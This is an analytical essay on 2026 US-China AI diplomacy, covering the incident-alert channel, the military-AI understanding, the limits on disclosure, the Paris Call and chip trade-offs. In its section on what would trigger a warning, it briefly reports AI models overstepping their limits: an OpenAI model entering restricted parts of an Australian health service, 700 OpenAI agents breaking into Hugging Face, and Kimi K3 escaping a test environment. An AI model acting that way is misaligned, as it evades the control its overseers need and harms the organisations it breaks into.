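Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He didn't explain how the system would work. Only twelve days earlier, on 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with their government's awareness (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing called the accusation groundless.

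Bessent and He set up the AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism and had already held the first session, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This helps because the two men meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models or defends computer networks, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too. The incident channel that Karson and Koh designed would have relied on diplomats and AI specialists instead.

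Xi Jinping then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today reprinted its wording on AI in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

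| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which both leaders agreed to use | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | "Established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
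| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
| Duty to send a warning | None | None |

The American and Chinese texts match closely, which the Geneva talks did not achieve. They differ most clearly in what they call the technology. According to the White House, Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" ("SI"), but his foreign ministry kept "AI" even in its English version. The difference is probably only one of labels, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could still cause trouble if American officials later decided that "SI" meant only the most advanced models, because an attack on a power station by a cheap model would then count as an incident for China but not for the United States.

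According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That arrangement would be separate from the AI channel, so officials would need to know which to use if a military AI system malfunctioned.

The White House quickly set a limit on the dialogue with China. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An exchange of warnings would stay within that limit, but a joint body with power over American companies would not.

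### What would trigger a warning

As of 17 November, public statements about the U.S.-China incident channel did not name its staff, define a reportable incident or explain what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) had raised similar questions in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

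Bessent has described the trigger in two ways. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was describing serious incidents involving a government's own models. Three events from 2026 show how much depends on the definition:

- In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients.
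- In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.
- In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

All three incidents involved American or Chinese models, and at least the Hugging Face attack was plainly serious, but none of the affected organisations was in the rival country. If the channel covers only incidents that reach the other side's networks, none of the three would qualify. If it covers any serious failure of a country's models, Washington should probably have reported at least one of them to Beijing. The Kimi K3 escape is a harder case, because the Chinese government may not have known about it before the British did.

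The narrower definition seems a better place to start because it would produce fewer messages and covers the cases in which a mistake is most dangerous. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. That danger is greatest when the failure happens on that government's own computers.

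### Bessent's speech on testing

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

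This was an American official's expectation. China's summary of the September agreement didn't list either topic, as EconoTimes noted.

Exchanging testing practices would also reveal less than it might seem to, because the two sides could agree on the test conditions for a common capability threshold without naming a model or giving a score. They would have to be more careful with the details of dangerous tests, since those details could help attackers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

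### The spoken understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

Requiring human involvement in every military decision is very different from requiring it only for major actions. An air-defence system that picks which incoming missile to shoot at first is making a military decision, and waiting for a person might defeat its purpose. A rule about major actions would leave such systems alone, but someone would have to decide whether a large cyberattack is major. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets after ten seconds has been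 involved.

The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The closest Chinese wording is in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention the armed forces. The sentence from Lima covered only nuclear weapons, but it was in writing and much clearer.

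Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Liao said that unless governments specify which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but the White House did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement went further than his position in September, when he agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

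Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin also issued a declaration on peace. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes its topics as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

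### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the exchange they had promised for November. Bessent had said in September that the next meeting would be in Shenzhen, and in his speech he said the summit would advance the dialogue. He travelled there with Trump, and the two presidents discussed AI. But the public accounts describe a conversation between leaders, not a working session on testing or incidents. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the summit as the exchange.

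The two governments will have other opportunities soon. Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The action plan could name the channel's staff and define an incident in a page or two.

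### How much the two sides must disclose

No published US-China text on AI requires either government to reveal a limited-access system or names any capability that both countries will restrict.

| Disclosure | Published commitment | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|
| That a system exists | None | Nothing specific |
| Its test results | None | Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, not results |
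| Its safeguards and users | None | Bessent expects to discuss human control in general |
| Use of the system | None | Nothing |
| Its weights or methods | None | Nothing |
| Incident notification | A channel, with no duty to use it | Warnings about serious incidents |

The understanding on military decisions doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because it concerns how a government uses an AI system. A state could keep a powerful hacking model secret and still comply, as long as a person approved its major attacks.

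An incident warning could unintentionally reveal a system's existence. If an unreleased American model broke into Chinese networks and Washington admitted it, Beijing would learn that the model existed and something about its abilities. This gives Washington a reason to stay silent, but Beijing might then mistake the break-in for an attack and retaliate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of this is 10% and the harm would be 100 units. A warning would reduce the chance to 4%, but revealing the model would cause 3 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units with silence and 7 with a warning, so Washington should warn. If the break-in were so well hidden that the chance of retaliation was only 2%, the expected harm would be 2 units with silence and at least 3 with a warning.

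A voluntary channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other side is likely to notice anyway. It would do much less to reveal hidden incidents, and would almost never lead a government to disclose a secret system that was working as intended.

### The Paris Call

Six other countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed a separate agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. The signers promised to have AI models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits for risk, and a safety group complained that the text lacked teeth, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

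OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories therefore include the developers of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra but not the US government, which restricted Anthropic's models in June. If the US government ordered a company to keep an incident secret, a voluntary promise to France probably wouldn't take priority.

Unlike the US-China agreement, the Paris Call includes companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thought the lack of private-sector involvement was a serious gap in the American and Chinese plans. A developer will usually know about an escaped model before any government does. If OpenAI and Anthropic build a system for sending alerts under the Paris Call, they could also use it to inform Washington, which could then decide whether to warn Beijing. But this system wouldn't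 cover incidents at Google or Meta, which would have to report them some other way.

### The case that these steps matter

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said the notification system could become the first mechanism between the two countries designed specifically for AI crises. He argued that it doesn't require them to trust each other, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. His argument is persuasive because a government can want to know that an attack was an accident even if it distrusts its rival in every other way. Missile-launch notices have also continued for a long time, which suggests that a small agreement can last through terrible relations.

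The two governments have made progress since 2024, when the Geneva talks ended without a joint statement or a follow-up. Two years later, both have published nearly the same commitment and put senior officials in charge of it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, considered the September meeting a success because the two sides had committed to keep talking. He thought they could discuss more sensitive subjects later, such as distillation and the use of AI in weapons.

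The agreement also reveals almost nothing about either country's AI systems, doesn't slow down their developers, and costs little to run. Preventing even one dangerous misunderstanding in a decade would justify the salaries of the people who staff the channel.

### The case that they are empty, or help a rival

Critics can reply that the channel might not prevent even one incident. Beijing has left earlier hotlines unanswered, and officials could easily ignore this one too, because it has no staff, no definition of an incident and no duty to warn. Harjani accepted that the mechanism was easily achievable but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively, and expected it to do little to reduce competition. Summits can make matters worse if they persuade the public that governments have the problem under control.

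A government could also use the channel to deceive its rival. It could attack deliberately, report that one of its models had escaped, and gain a few hours while the rival decided whether to believe it. A warning should therefore include facts the recipient can check, and the recipient should keep defending itself while it checks them. A government that reported several escapes that happened to benefit it would soon lose credibility.

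Sharing general testing standards reveals little, and testers in Britain and the United States have already published many of them. American critics may still object to giving testing advice to a country whose companies their government has just accused of copying American models.

The steps seem worth taking, mainly because they reveal so little. For the same reason, they do almost nothing yet to reassure a government that fears a rival's secret system.

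### Chips and safety promises

China might disclose more in exchange for something it wants, most obviously advanced chips. Washington has not offered that trade. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead.

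The best argument for refusing to trade is that China would get chips it could keep for years, while the United States would get a promise it could not easily verify. If China broke that promise, the United States could not take the chips back. The chips would also help China build the kind of system that the promise was supposed to cover.

But refusing also has drawbacks. From Beijing's point of view, a country that limits China's access to chips and then proposes safety talks may simply be trying to protect its own lead. Chen told Lim and Kok that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. The same disagreement spoiled the talks in Geneva, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule.

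Remote access to chips might be easier to trade than the chips themselves. The United States could license Chinese companies to rent a limited number of chips in data centres abroad, then withdraw the licences within days if China stopped sending the agreed disclosures. The companies would keep anything they had already trained, but the risk would be smaller than with a shipment of hardware. Neither government has proposed this publicly.

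The overlap with trade also gives the AI talks an awkward deadline. The two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the officials who would have to extend it are also supposed to set up the incident channel.
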